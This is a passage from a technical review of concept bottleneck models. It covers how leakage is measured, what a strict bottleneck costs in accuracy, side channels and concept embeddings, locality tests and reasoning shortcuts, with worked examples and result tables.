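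ICL differs slightly from interconcept leakage as defined earlier, because it compares a learned value with the other concept's learned value instead of its true label. The difference matters when both values leak the task label. Suppose the coin example had two copies of the encoder, for two unrelated rare concepts, and each copy's value independently matched the coin 90% of the time. The two values would agree 82% of the time and share about 0.32 bits, giving an ICL of 0.32, even though neither value would carry any information about whether the other concept is present.

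CTL and ICL can also both miss a code that is spread over several concepts. Suppose the label is a coin flip, and half of all images are bright, whatever the label. Concept A's value is slightly higher for bright images. Concept B's value is slightly higher for bright images labeled heads and dark images labeled tails. Neither value alone predicts the label or the other value, so both scores are zero. Yet the two values together determine the label exactly. A linear label predictor could not use this code, but a small network could.

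Researchers have to estimate mutual information from a finite sample. Parisini and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour method, which gives a high estimate when examples with similar concept values tend to share a label. The method's bias depends on the number of dimensions, so it cannot fairly compare a 16-number vector with a yes-or-no label. For concept embedding models, they therefore reported the information in the vectors without subtracting a baseline. These figures can be used to rank such models, but not to tell how much of the information is leakage.

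Other researchers have begun to use the scores. *CBM-Bench* (2026) measures leakage with CTL, and *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses versions of both scores to study whether leakage rises with errors in detecting concepts.

### The older impurity scores

*Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* (2023) introduced two earlier scores. One, the oracle impurity score, measures how well the learned value of one concept predicts the true label of another. For every ordered pair of concepts, the evaluator trains a small network to make this prediction and records its AUC, then repeats the process with true labels in place of learned values. The score is a distance between the two resulting tables of AUCs. For the 112 bird concepts, the learned values alone require 12,432 networks.

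This score leaves out the final label, so it cannot measure concepts-task leakage. It also rises when a learned value predicts another concept worse than the true label would, because it counts differences in both directions. Repeated measurements of the same model vary because the networks start from random weights. For the three pairs of models above, the uncertainty was too large to tell which model leaked more, whereas CTL and ICL identified the leakier model every time.

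The niche impurity score measures information spread over groups of concepts. For each concept, it excludes the learned values most closely related to that concept and tests how well the remaining values together predict it. A score near 0.5 means they predict it no better than chance. The score has no baseline from true labels, so it can be high just because black wings and black tails often occur together.

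Parisini and colleagues tested all four scores on hard models, which they treat as free of leakage because the encoder trains separately and passes on only 0s and 1s. CTL and ICL were close to zero on every dataset. The oracle impurity score was well above zero, about as high as for models with substantial leakage. The niche impurity score was high for every model, and on the three pairs it tended to be lower for the model that leaked more.

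*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) still uses the impurity scores to argue that its training method reduces leakage. This is weak evidence, given how the scores behave on hard models, and it is irrelevant to concepts-task leakage.

An encoder can also predict a concept from the wrong part of the image. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) compared networks of different depths on images with two objects. The networks differed in how much their predictions for a concept depended on regions away from it, but both impurity scores were low for all of them. CTL and ICL should have the same limitation. If wing and tail colour always match in the data, an encoder that predicts wing colour from the tail gives the right values, so comparing those values with the labels on that data cannot reveal the problem.

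### Do the scores predict behaviour?

To validate CTL and ICL, Parisini and colleagues trained soft and logit models with six to nine settings of λ on each dataset, including HAM10K, a set of skin-lesion photographs with 18 concepts. They then calculated how strongly each leakage score correlated with the intervention score.

| Dataset | CTL | ICL | Oracle impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy, weakly correlated concepts | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
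| TabularToy, strongly correlated concepts | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| dSprites, uncorrelated concepts | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| dSprites, correlated concepts | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 3dshapes, uncorrelated concepts | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 3dshapes, correlated concepts | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| CUB | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| HAM10K | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

CTL correlated with the intervention score more strongly than the oracle impurity score did on all eight datasets, and its correlation was statistically significant on each. The paper says that ICL also outperforms the oracle impurity score on every dataset, but in its figures ICL is slightly behind on three. The correlations also tend to be weaker where the true concepts are themselves correlated, as they usually are in real data. On HAM10K, the only medical dataset, CTL accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the intervention score,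 compared with about half on CUB.

Even an ideal leakage score would not correlate perfectly with the intervention score, because CTL measures how much extra information a value carries, while the intervention score depends on how much the label predictor relies on that information. Parisini and colleagues call intervention performance a coarse indicator. If accuracy falls after a full intervention, the model has leaked, but it may still have leaked if accuracy does not fall.

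A concept embedding model can have an intervention score of zero and still leak heavily. The model computes two vectors for each concept from the image, one for "present" and one for "absent", and an intervention only selects between them. Anything else the selected vector encodes about the image still reaches the label predictor.

### Comparing predictions from learned and true concepts

A simpler approach is to ask whether a model predicts the label better than its true concepts would allow. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, define leakage as this surplus accuracy:

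$$\Lambda=\max(\mathrm{ACC}_{\text{model}}-\mathrm{ACC}_{\text{optimal}},\,0)$$

ACC_optimal is the accuracy of the best possible predictor that uses the true concepts. One experiment used small pictures of clothing and eight concepts that were too general to separate every type of garment. A classifier trained on the true concepts was 60% accurate, while an ordinary bottleneck model was 91% accurate, 31 points higher.

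None of their models without a side channel showed a surplus on the other three datasets. On two of these, including CUB, the true concepts predicted the label with 100% accuracy, so no model could have shown a surplus however much it leaked. The measure also does not apply to models with a side channel, which can legitimately predict the label more accurately than the true concepts do.

Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, partly avoid this ceiling by starting with the concepts least correlated with the label, which should be nearly useless for predicting it. They add the remaining concepts one at a time, in order of increasing correlation, and at each step predict the label once from true concept labels and once from learned values. Their score, which ranges from 0 to 1, averages the gaps where the learned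 values predict better.

A standard bottleneck model scored 0.41 on celebrity photographs labelled by gender, and the concepts "big lips" and "bald" seemed to leak the most. On CUB, a standard model scored 0.10. Debole and colleagues note that the test can miss information encoded non-linearly, because it uses linear classifiers. For example, it would miss the brightness code described above.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, consider all the concepts together. Their measure is the information that the learned values carry about the label once all the true concepts are known:

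$$I(y;\hat c\mid c)=H(y\mid c)-H(y\mid \hat c,c)$$

One estimate of leakage compares two classifiers. The first predicts the label from the true concepts, and the second also receives the learned values. The estimated leakage is the difference between their average log losses. In the coin example, the first classifier's loss is 1 bit and the second's is 0.469 bits, so the estimate is again 0.531 bits. This measure would also detect the brightness code if the classifier were flexible enough.

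This test has the same form as the condition that c_diamond should track nothing besides D, I(c_diamond; Z | D) = 0, with the true concepts in place of D and the label in place of Z. But Z stood for any other feature of the world, and this kind of test covers only the feature the evaluator chose.

The estimate depends on the classifiers. If the second one fails to use the learned values, the estimate can miss leakage, and if the first one fails to make full use of the true concepts, the estimate can show leakage that isn't there. Makonnen and colleagues tested the estimates on artificial data in which they controlled how much information leaked. The estimates generally fell as the leakage did, most reliably with XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. Some other classifiers, especially random forests, gave negative estimates, although the true amount of information cannot be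 negative. They also trained some joint models and found that the estimated leakage fell as λ rose, but these tests also used artificial data.

This measure has the same ceiling on CUB as surplus accuracy. If the true concepts determine the species, H(y|c) is zero, so the measure is zero for every model. CTL can still detect leakage in that case, because a single true concept leaves plenty of uncertainty about the species.

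All of these measures treat the human labels as correct. If a crowdworker misjudges a wing colour and the encoder gets it right, the encoder's value may predict the species better than the label does, and the improvement will count as leakage. On CUB, the usual labels can also hide leakage, because majority voting adds information about the species to them and so raises the baseline.

### A model that does not use its concepts

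In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) built a synthetic benchmark that reveals another blind spot. Models classify pictures of imaginary robots as Glorps or Drents, and the concepts describe body parts. The researchers trained four designs on the same 12 concepts: a standard bottleneck, a concept embedding model, a probabilistic model (which represents each concept by a distribution) and an energy-based model. Until someone intervenes, the energy-based model predicts the label from its encoding of the image and displays its concept predictions alongside.

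They also tested each model by giving it its own concept predictions, rounded to 0 or 1, as if a person had supplied them. Rounding doesn't change the model's answers about the concepts, so a model that relies only on those answers should lose no accuracy. The last column gives the change in accuracy for the robots on which they intervened.

| Model | CTL | ICL | Change in accuracy with own rounded concepts |
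|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 0.0523 | 0.0124 | 0.0 points |
| Concept embedding | 0.0982 | 0.0240 | −18.0 points |
| Probabilistic | 0.1084 | 0.0414 | −17.7 points |
| Energy-based | 0.0017 | 0.0000 | −6.0 points |

The energy-based model had by far the least leakage as measured by CTL and ICL in a single run. This is because it does not need its concept values to predict the label, so they contain almost no extra information. When it had to predict from its concepts in the test, it lost 6 points.

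The standard bottleneck shows the opposite mismatch, since its values contained some extra information but it lost no accuracy on the test. Its label predictor had been trained on true 0s and 1s, so it never learned to use that information. When Skirzyński and colleagues used machine-made concepts instead, all four designs lost between 4 and 45 points of accuracy on the test.

A leakage score is therefore informative only if the evaluator applies it to everything the label predictor receives. The probabilities that a concept embedding model displays can also mislead. When Parisini and colleagues strengthened the concept supervision, the CTL and ICL scores of those probabilities fell, but the vectors that the label predictor used carried more information about other concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga accounts for side channels by treating any path from the input to the label predictor as a concept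 representation that all the concepts share and that can leak. The energy-based model's encoding of the image would then count as a large leak.

The shuffling test that Park used should also expose such a model, because the model could still predict the label from the image. The test requires no estimate of mutual information, but it evaluates a design and its training procedure, so a developer who wants to know whether a particular trained model leaks would still have to examine that model.

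## How much accuracy does a strict bottleneck cost?

A strict bottleneck passes on nothing about the input except the named concepts. In principle it costs no accuracy as long as the concepts contain everything in the input that bears on the label. Espinosa Zarlenga writes this condition as

$$I(Y;X\mid C)=0$$

where X is the input, Y the label and C the true concepts. If the condition fails, the left side gives the amount of missing information in bits.

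Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, built a task in which the concepts don't fully determine the class. They took eight yes-or-no attributes from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and made each combination a class, for 256 classes in total. Only six of the attributes served as concepts, so knowing all six true values still leaves four possible classes. If the two missing attributes were fair coin flips unrelated to the rest, the concepts would lack two bits of information about the class, and a strict bottleneck could be right at most 25% of the time, even with a perfect encoder.

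A real bottleneck can still lose accuracy even when the condition is met, because the encoder can get concepts wrong and the label predictor can be too simple to use them.

### The first results on birds and knees

In 2020, Koh and colleagues compared their three training schemes with networks that had no bottleneck. The knee errors are root mean square errors on a scale from 0 to 3.

| Model | Bird species, error | Knee grade, error |
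|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | 17.3% | 0.443 |
| Ordinary network that also predicts concepts | 16.2% | 0.425 |

The network in the last row was trained on the same concept labels, but its prediction did not have to go through the concepts. It had the lowest error on birds, so learning from the concept labels did not reduce accuracy there. Requiring the prediction to go through the concepts raised the error by 4 to 8 points, depending on the training scheme. The joint model had the smallest increase, but it also had the most opportunity to leak information. Its error rose to 22.4% when it passed on probabilities instead of logits.

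The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knee-grading task. Radiologists use these ten concepts when they assign the grade, so the concepts should contain most of what the label depends on. The sequential model also needed only a quarter of the training data to match the ordinary network.

Koh and colleagues explain how a bottleneck can help with a simple linear case, in which the concepts are a noisy function of the input and the label is a noisy function of the concepts. Excess error is the error above the best achievable. With many training examples, the excess error of an independent bottleneck, divided by that of a model that predicts the label directly, approaches

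$$1-\Big(1-\frac{k}{d}\Big)\cdot\frac{\sigma_Y^2}{\sigma_C^2+\sigma_Y^2}$$

Here k is the number of concepts, d is the number of input features, and the two variances measure the noise in the label and in the concepts. With 10 concepts, 1,000 features and nine times as much noise in the label as in the concepts, the ratio is about 0.11. If the concepts instead have nine times as much noise as the label, the ratio is 0.90 and the bottleneck hardly helps.

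A bottleneck can also improve accuracy when the test images differ from the training images. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misclassified 63% of the test images, while the bottleneck models misclassified 48% to 50%. Several species share each concept, so a concept is less tied to any one background than a species is.

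### Why the bird data flatter the method

Two knees with the same grade can have different concept labels. For the birds, however, majority voting gives every member of a species the same labels, and no two species have the same full set. The true concepts therefore determine the species, so the image adds no further information about it, and I(Y;X|C) is zero by construction.

This completeness comes from the vote, which Koh and colleagues introduced to reduce noise in the original labels. Parisini and colleagues found that a linear predictor identifies every bird from the voted attributes. So the independent model's 24% error on CUB must come almost entirely from its encoder, which got 3.4% of the concepts wrong, or about four attributes per bird. This standard benchmark can therefore be used to measure how much accuracy is lost through encoder mistakes, but not through missing concepts.

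When Espinosa Zarlenga removed concepts from CUB in 2026, models that limit leakage lost the most accuracy. An independent model with 22 of the 112 concepts identified 47.6% of the birds. Koh and colleagues' independent model identified 76% with all 112, but the two results are only roughly comparable because the models used different image networks.

A model with the same 22 concepts and a side channel of 500 unlabelled numbers reached 73.3% accuracy, almost 26 points more than the model with a strict bottleneck. The photographs therefore contained useful information that the strict bottleneck kept from the label predictor.

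### Missing concepts or a weak predictor?

A bottleneck can also lose accuracy even when its concepts fully determine the label. Suppose the label is whether exactly one of two concepts is present. A linear predictor cannot compute this from 0s and 1s, and if all four combinations are equally common, it classifies at most 75% of cases correctly.

Parisini and colleagues measured the two kinds of loss separately. In one test they removed a large share of the concepts. In another they kept every concept but changed the label to a non-linear function of them, and used a linear predictor. All the predictors received true concepts, so encoder errors did not affect the results.

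| Dataset | All concepts | Some concepts removed | All concepts, predictor too simple |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | 100% | 78.6% | 68.7% |
| dSprites | 100% | 74.9% | 80.7% |
| 3dshapes | 100% | 65.5% | 85.9% |
| CUB | 100% | 83.6% | not tested |
| HAM10K | 99.9% | 84.0% | not tested |

An incomplete concept set and a predictor that is too weak are hard to tell apart in a finished model, since both lower accuracy and encourage leakage. Parisini and colleagues therefore recommend fitting several predictors to the true concept labels before training an encoder, starting with a linear one. If the linear predictor does badly and a more flexible one does well, the concepts are sufficient and the linear predictor was too weak. If even the most flexible predictor does badly, the concept set is probably incomplete. The predictors should be judged against an ordinary network that works directly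 from the image, because some labels can't be fully predicted even from the whole image.

A weak predictor can be replaced with a more flexible one, though people may no longer be able to interpret its weights. An incomplete set of concepts is harder to fix. Parisini and colleagues conclude that if no further concept labels are available, the task does not suit a concept-based model. Espinosa Zarlenga would rather let some extra information through, and two main designs do this.

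### Concept embeddings

For each concept, a concept embedding model computes one vector for "present", $\hat c_j^+$, and one for "absent", $\hat c_j^-$. It uses both to estimate the probability $\hat p_j$ that concept j is present, and then mixes them in that proportion:

$$\hat c_j=\hat p_j\,\hat c_j^+ +(1-\hat p_j)\,\hat c_j^-$$

The label predictor receives the mixed vectors. In the bird experiments of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, each vector had 16 numbers, so the predictor received 1,792 numbers for the 112 concepts.

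In an invented example with two-number vectors, one bird's "present" vector for black wings is (3, 1), its "absent" vector is (−1, 2) and the probability is 0.9, so the mixture is (2.6, 1.1). A second bird has the same "absent" vector and probability, but its "present" vector is (3, 5), so its mixture is (2.6, 4.7). A person who inspects the model sees 0.9 for both birds, but the label predictor receives different vectors.

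The embedding design recovers the lost accuracy. On the CelebA task with two missing attributes, the embedding model was 5 percentage points more accurate than a network trained without concept labels. On an artificial task whose concepts recorded only the rough direction of two arrows, models that represented each concept as a vector were up to 45 percentage points more accurate than models that used a single number.

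Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues argue that all the information still flows through the concepts, because the concept labels supervise the whole embedding. Parisini and colleagues disagree because the concept loss applies only to the concept probability, so the vectors can carry anything else about the image as long as they also yield the right probability. Across their embedding models, label accuracy closely followed how much information the vectors carried about the label, and did not follow concept accuracy. They also point out that removing up to 90% of the CUB concepts, about a hundred of them, leaves the accuracy of these models essentially unchanged. Accuracy should have fallen if the named concepts were supplying the information.

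The two groups interpret some of the same evidence differently. Birds of the same species have similar vectors for "has white wings". Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues present this as a sign that the model has learned a meaningful hierarchy, first by wing colour and then by species. But a value for white wings that also identifies the species is a clear case of concepts-task leakage. In another test, they trained a model on 28 of the bird concepts and then predicted the other 84 from its vectors with 94% accuracy. They treat this as evidence that the vectors are interpretable. Some of that accuracy is legitimate, because bird attributes are correlated, but any information beyond those correlations is also leakage.

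To make the model respond to corrections, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues set each probability to its true value a quarter of the time during training. The label predictor then receives only the vector that matches the truth. Parisini and colleagues found that on CUB and TabularToy, the matching vector came to carry more information about the label than the other vector did. They call this alignment leakage, and it did not appear on their other three datasets.

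### Side channels

A side channel keeps each concept as a single number and separately carries information that the concepts leave out. A hybrid model places unlabelled numbers next to the concepts, like the 500 in the bird experiment. One kind of residual model computes a score from the concepts and adds a correction computed from the image. In a third design, the side channel selects which of several learned rules the model applies to the concepts.

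In a hybrid model, the extra information is at least not labelled with a concept's name. But the concepts explain only part of each prediction, and perhaps very little of it. The usual training loss doesn't prevent the label predictor from ignoring the concepts altogether, and Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that correcting the concepts in hybrid models barely changed the models' accuracy.

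Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, describe all these designs with one formula, in which z is the content of the side channel:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{c,z}p(c\mid x)\,p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid c,z)$$

Concept embedding models fit it as well, with the "present" and "absent" vectors as z. To switch the side channel off, Debot and Marra replace p(z|x) with a distribution p(z) that is the same for every image, for example the average over the training images. The Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of images for which the model predicts the same label with the side channel on and off. If 600 predictions out of 1,000 stay the same, the score is 60%. (The paper gives this estimate a margin of error of 2 points, but its own formula implies about 4.)

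Models trained only for accuracy had low scores, even on a task where the side channel was unnecessary because the concepts were the two handwritten digits to be added. Heavy use of a side channel therefore doesn't prove that concepts are missing.

Debot and Marra then added a training penalty for any difference between the predictions with the side channel on and off. On the addition task, models with a flexible label predictor became both accurate and independent of the side channel. Models with a linear predictor could be only one or the other, since the side channel was making up for the weak predictor. For instance, when a label requires exactly one of two concepts to be present, the side channel can supply "A without B" and "B without A", and the linear predictor only has to add them.

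On CelebA, where the concepts are insufficient, developers have to choose how much accuracy to give up to make a model rely more on the named concepts. The initial loss can be small. In a linear model that predicts whether a face is young, the penalty lowered the best accuracy from 84.9% to 84.8%, while the largest weights moved from unnamed numbers to concepts such as grey hair.

The score has two weaknesses. If 80% of the faces are young, a model that answers "young" whenever its side channel is off could score about 80% without using its concepts. The score can also mislead if the concepts themselves leak. In a jointly trained model, the penalty might move the extra information from the side channel into the concept values.

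### Finding the missing concept

Concept embeddings and side channels recover accuracy without naming the missing information. The alternative is to find the missing concept and add it. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, propose a way to detect when a network uses something absent from the human concept set.

The paper gives the example of a traveller who believes that the Earth is flat and knows two concepts, the distance to the North Pole and the distance to the South Pole. On the surface, getting closer to one pole means getting farther from the other, but a traveller who descends towards the centre of the Earth gets closer to both. The paper uses the term "concept frustration" for this kind of contradiction, in which two concepts change in opposite directions but are both related in the same way to a third, here depth.

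To look for it, the researchers train three models on the features of one pretrained network:

- A concept bottleneck model supplies one direction in feature space for each named concept.
- A sparse autoencoder, which breaks the features into many directions without using labels, supplies candidates for unnamed concepts.
- An ordinary classifier shows which directions affect the label most when the prediction is uncertain, and the comparisons give those directions more weight.

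The similarity between two directions ranges from −1 to 1. Suppose two named concepts have a similarity of −0.5, and an unnamed direction has similarities of −0.8 and −0.6 with them. The product of the last two is +0.48, which is positive, while the similarity between the named concepts is negative. The three directions are therefore frustrated, with a strength of 0.48. The score for a pair of named concepts is the strength of the strongest such conflict across all unnamed directions.

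The method passed two tests on real data. In one, models detected sarcastic headlines from positive and negative sentiment, and the missing concept was the intensity of the sentiment. In the other, they told gulls from terns by white upperparts and a gull-like shape, and the missing concept was a solid wing pattern. In both tests, the score was higher when the bottleneck lacked the third concept than when it included it. Similarities that were not weighted by effect on the label showed no difference.

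This evidence is weak. Each test had a p-value of 0.049, based on ten training runs on overlapping data. The researchers also knew the missing concept beforehand and chose it because it conflicted with the other two. They have not yet shown that the method can find a concept nobody had thought of, and someone would still have to work out what the unnamed direction represents.

A concept can also be missing without causing any contradiction. For a simplified model in which all quantities follow bell curves, Parisini and colleagues derived the best accuracy that the named concepts allow:

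$$\text{accuracy}=\frac12+\frac1\pi\arctan\sqrt{\frac{S}{N}}$$

S is the strength of the signal in the named concepts, including what can be predicted from them about the missing ones. N is the strength of everything that affects the label but can't be predicted from the named concepts, including label noise. Suppose the label is "yes" when the sum of two quantities is positive, and only the first is a named concept. If the second is unrelated to the first and varies by the same amount, S equals N and the best accuracy is 75%. If the second also tends to rise by half a unit for each unit of the first, the best accuracy is 81%, and if it tends to fall by half a unit, 65%. A search for frustration could miss the unrelated quantity because it doesn't conflict with anything, but leaving it out lowers the best accuracy from 100% to 75%.

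## Can a model predict every concept label correctly and still mean something else?

A concept value can leak no extra information and still track the wrong feature. If wings and tails always match in colour, for example, an encoder can compute "black tail" from the wings and be right every time. The fault appears only when a bird's wings and tail differ in colour.

To detect a mismatch between a concept's name and what the encoder has learned, researchers have to find out which part of the input the concept value depends on, or test the encoder on inputs that don't follow the usual pattern.

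### Which part of the image matters

A saliency map marks the pixels that most affect an output. Margeloiu and colleagues made these maps for single concepts on CUB, mainly with Integrated Gradients. This method starts from a baseline image (here, random noise), gradually changes it into the photograph, and adds up each pixel's effect on the output along the way. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird. All three saliency methods they used produced maps for "leg color" that missed the legs.

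Both models predicted these concepts correctly, so prediction errors do not explain the maps. The label loss does not explain them either, because the independently trained encoder gave much the same result as the jointly trained one.

*Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) found that different concepts often have similar maps. In one model, "brown upperparts", "striped breast" and "bill shorter than head" all depended on similar regions of a sparrow. A map that covers the right part is therefore weak evidence on its own that the model has learned the named concept, since it may be using the same pixels to predict several others.

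Saliency maps are also unreliable. Margeloiu and colleagues suspected that existing saliency methods might not suit concept bottlenecks, and *CBM-Bench* shows that results depend heavily on the method. It measures the share of a map's positive weight that falls inside the image region the concept refers to. For a standard bottleneck on CUB, the share was 28% with one common method, 65% with a variant of it and 22% with a third method.

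Covering part of the image is a more direct test. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* defines a concept's local region as the smallest set of input features that fully determines it, such as the pixels of the tail for "tail colour". If an encoder respects locality, covering this region should change the concept value and covering an unrelated region should not. These are the average changes, on a scale from 0 to 1:

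| Dataset | Model | Named part covered | Unrelated part covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | Standard bottleneck | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CUB | Concept embedding | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| CUB | Probabilistic | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| COCO | Standard bottleneck | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| COCO | Concept embedding | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| COCO | Probabilistic | 0.024 | 0.008 |

On CUB, a dataset of bird photographs, covering the body part named in a concept affected the model's prediction of that concept barely more than covering another part. For example, with the tail blacked out, the model still predicted the tail's colour, apparently from the body or head.

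A black patch looks unnatural, but filling it with average pixel values instead gave similar results. Other groups have found the same insensitivity. When Saralajew and colleagues blurred the part that a concept names, a concept embedding model's probability fell by only 0.034, which was 0.017 more than when they blurred a random patch. Yet blurring the named part changed the predicted species in 19% of cases. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) also deleted the regions that concepts name. According to Saralajew and colleagues, the scores of models trained without human concept labels kept 87% to 90% of their value.

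### A stricter test on simple shapes

The parts of a bird tend to match in real photographs, so an encoder can use one part to help predict the concept label for another. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* therefore also used artificial images with a triangle or a square at each of several positions. The shapes were independent, so an encoder could not use one to predict another. All the encoders reached perfect concept accuracy on these images.

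The test fixed the pixels of one shape and searched for changes to the rest of the image that would alter that shape's value the most. The value could move by more than 0.9, almost the full range, in seven-layer encoders, and by at least 0.4 in every encoder. Weight decay and adversarial training, two standard ways to make networks more robust, did not bring the maximum change below 0.6 without reducing accuracy.

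This is a severe test, because the search can produce images unlike any in the data. In a simpler masking test, covering the named shape changed the seven-layer encoder's value by 0.50, while covering another shape changed it by only 0.05. So an encoder can depend on the right region in ordinary images and still respond to the wrong one in images produced by a search, which matters if a planner does the searching.

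The paper recommends concept embedding and probabilistic models, partly because they did better than the standard model in the search test, scoring 0.72 and 0.64 against 1.00 (lower is better). But the masking results count against this recommendation. On the same shapes, the embedding model's value changed almost as much when another shape was covered (0.36) as when the named one was (0.38).

### Labels that reward the wrong part

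On CUB, the training labels partly explain the failure. The voted labels describe parts even when they are hidden, so an encoder scores better if it can predict the labels for a wing that isn't visible. To measure the effect, Saralajew and colleagues checked where in the photograph each concept had its strongest response, using their encoder with patches of 33 by 33 pixels. They counted a hit if that location was close to the named part.

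With voted labels, 80% of the responses for head concepts were hits, but only 18% of those for body concepts were. Most body, wing and tail concepts responded to the head, which is the most useful part for telling species apart. With labels for the individual photographs, the hit rates were 59% for the head and 46% for the body, but still only 8% for tails and 4% for legs.

*Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) warned for similar reasons against concluding from such datasets that bottleneck models cannot use meaningful features. But *CBM-Bench* also found poor localisation on two other datasets. About 16% of the map's weight fell on the right region in PartImageNet, and about 5% in Pascal-Part. The parts in these images are small, which lowers the score of any blurry map.

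*CBM-Bench* also found this fault in hard models, which leaked almost nothing. On CUB, their concept accuracy was 96%, but only about 40% of their maps' weight was on the named part. Passing on only 0s and 1s limits how much information a concept value can carry, but doesn't affect which parts of the image the model uses to predict it.

More detailed supervision can improve this. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026) trained an encoder on annotated image regions as well as concept labels. For regions smaller than 1% of the image, its maps hit the right place 83.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% to 52.1% for three other models. The advantage shrank sharply without the region training. *SL-CBM* (2026) tried to improve localisation through the model's design, but on five of the six datasets in the same comparison, it did worse than every model trained on concept labels. But region labels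 are expensive, and a concept such as "medium-sized bird" has no region of its own.

### Concepts that occur together

Even when the labels are accurate, an encoder can rely on correlated concepts to predict a concept it can't see. In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023) removed the bill from a bird photograph, and the encoder still confidently predicted the bill's colour, length and shape. It still predicted two of the three when they removed the whole head.

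They then generated scenes in which they could control the correlation between concepts. Each scene held two to four solid objects of six possible shapes, and the encoder had to report which shapes were present. In one series, a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a ball made of flat triangles) were correlated to varying degrees during training but appeared independently in the test. Accuracy on the torus stayed high throughout, but accuracy on the icosphere dropped once the correlation reached about 0.9, or earlier with less training data. When the two always occurred together in training, the encoder was 99.5% accurate on the torus and 43.1% accurate on the icosphere, which is worse than guessing. It had learned to detect the torus and used that to predict both concepts.

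The usual concept accuracy did not reveal the problem when the test set had the same correlation as the training data. Heidemann and colleagues suggest splitting the test set for each pair of concepts, then comparing accuracy on images where both concepts are present or both absent with accuracy on images that show only one. On CUB, accuracy was lower on images that showed only one concept of a strongly correlated pair. A set of traffic signs had too few such images to check most pairs.

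Correlation between two concepts can also reduce accuracy on unrelated ones. When cubes and toruses always appeared together, accuracy on cylinders fell to 77%, although cylinders were correlated with neither. Heidemann and colleagues think that cubes and cylinders share visual features, which the network no longer learned once it could use the torus to predict the cube. Using a separate network for each concept restored accuracy on cylinders to 98% but did not solve the problem for the correlated pair. Giving extra weight to training scenes with only one of the pair helped more, raising accuracy on the icosphere from 72% to 81% at a correlation of 0.94.

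*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* derives how accurate an encoder can be without using the concept at all. Suppose it predicts s other concepts perfectly. Each of them takes a telling value in at least a fraction β of images, and that value gives away the target concept with an error of at most α. The encoder can then predict the target from the others with an error of at most

$$\alpha+(1-\beta)^s$$

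With three such concepts, β = 0.8 and α = 0.02, the error bound is 2.8%, so a model could predict "tail colour" with 97% accuracy without using any information from the tail. The proof multiplies probabilities as if the other concepts were independent, but bird attributes aren't, so the true error could be higher.

### Right answers from the wrong concepts

In all these experiments, the encoder learned from concept labels. These labels are expensive, so developers may supply few or none and hope that training on the final labels will teach the encoder the right concepts. In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) examine when this works. It can fail when the model learns a reasoning shortcut, which means that it predicts the final labels correctly using concepts with unintended meanings.

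The main example is a model that predicts whether the sum of two pictured digits is odd. The concepts are the two digits, and developers supply the correct rule for the label, which adds the two concept values and checks whether the result is odd. The encoder should read a 7 as 7 and a 2 as 2, but it could instead map every odd digit to 1 and every even digit to 0.

| Digits | True sum | Encoder's values | Their sum | Prediction |
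|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 2 | 9 | 1 and 0 | 1 | odd |
| 3 and 5 | 8 | 1 and 1 | 2 | even |
| 4 and 8 | 12 | 0 and 0 | 0 | even |

Every prediction is right, for these and all other pairs. The label loss is the same as for an encoder that reads the digits correctly, so training does not favor the intended solution. This is nearly the reverse of leakage, because the concept value contains less information than the digit it is named after. If the ten digits are equally common, a digit carries 3.3 bits and its parity only one.

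A few concept labels would reveal this encoder's error, because it classifies a 7 as a 1. But an encoder that swaps only 3 and 5 also predicts the parity of every sum correctly, and it would pass a check on any of the other eight digits. Bortolotti and colleagues mention a more serious case from autonomous driving. A model can confuse pedestrians with red lights, since the car has to stop for both, and then make poor decisions when the difference matters.

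### When the model also learns the rule

In an ordinary concept bottleneck model, the label predictor is also learned, so it can be wrong too. Bortolotti and colleagues call the result a joint reasoning shortcut. Suppose the training data contain every combination of even and odd digits except an even digit followed by an odd one. The encoder again reduces each digit to its parity, and the label predictor learns to subtract the second value from the first. Equal parities give 0, for "even", and odd then even gives 1 − 0 = 1, for "odd". The model predicts every training label correctly, but for a 2 followed by a 7 it computes 0 − 1 = −1, which is not a valid answer.

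In a small version of the task, they count 64 shortcuts when the rule is fixed and about 100,000 when the model learns it. The number grows partly because an encoder that outputs only 0 and 1 leaves most of the label predictor unused. A rule for two digits is a table with 100 entries, and such an encoder uses only four of them. The other 96 can have any value without changing any prediction on the training data.

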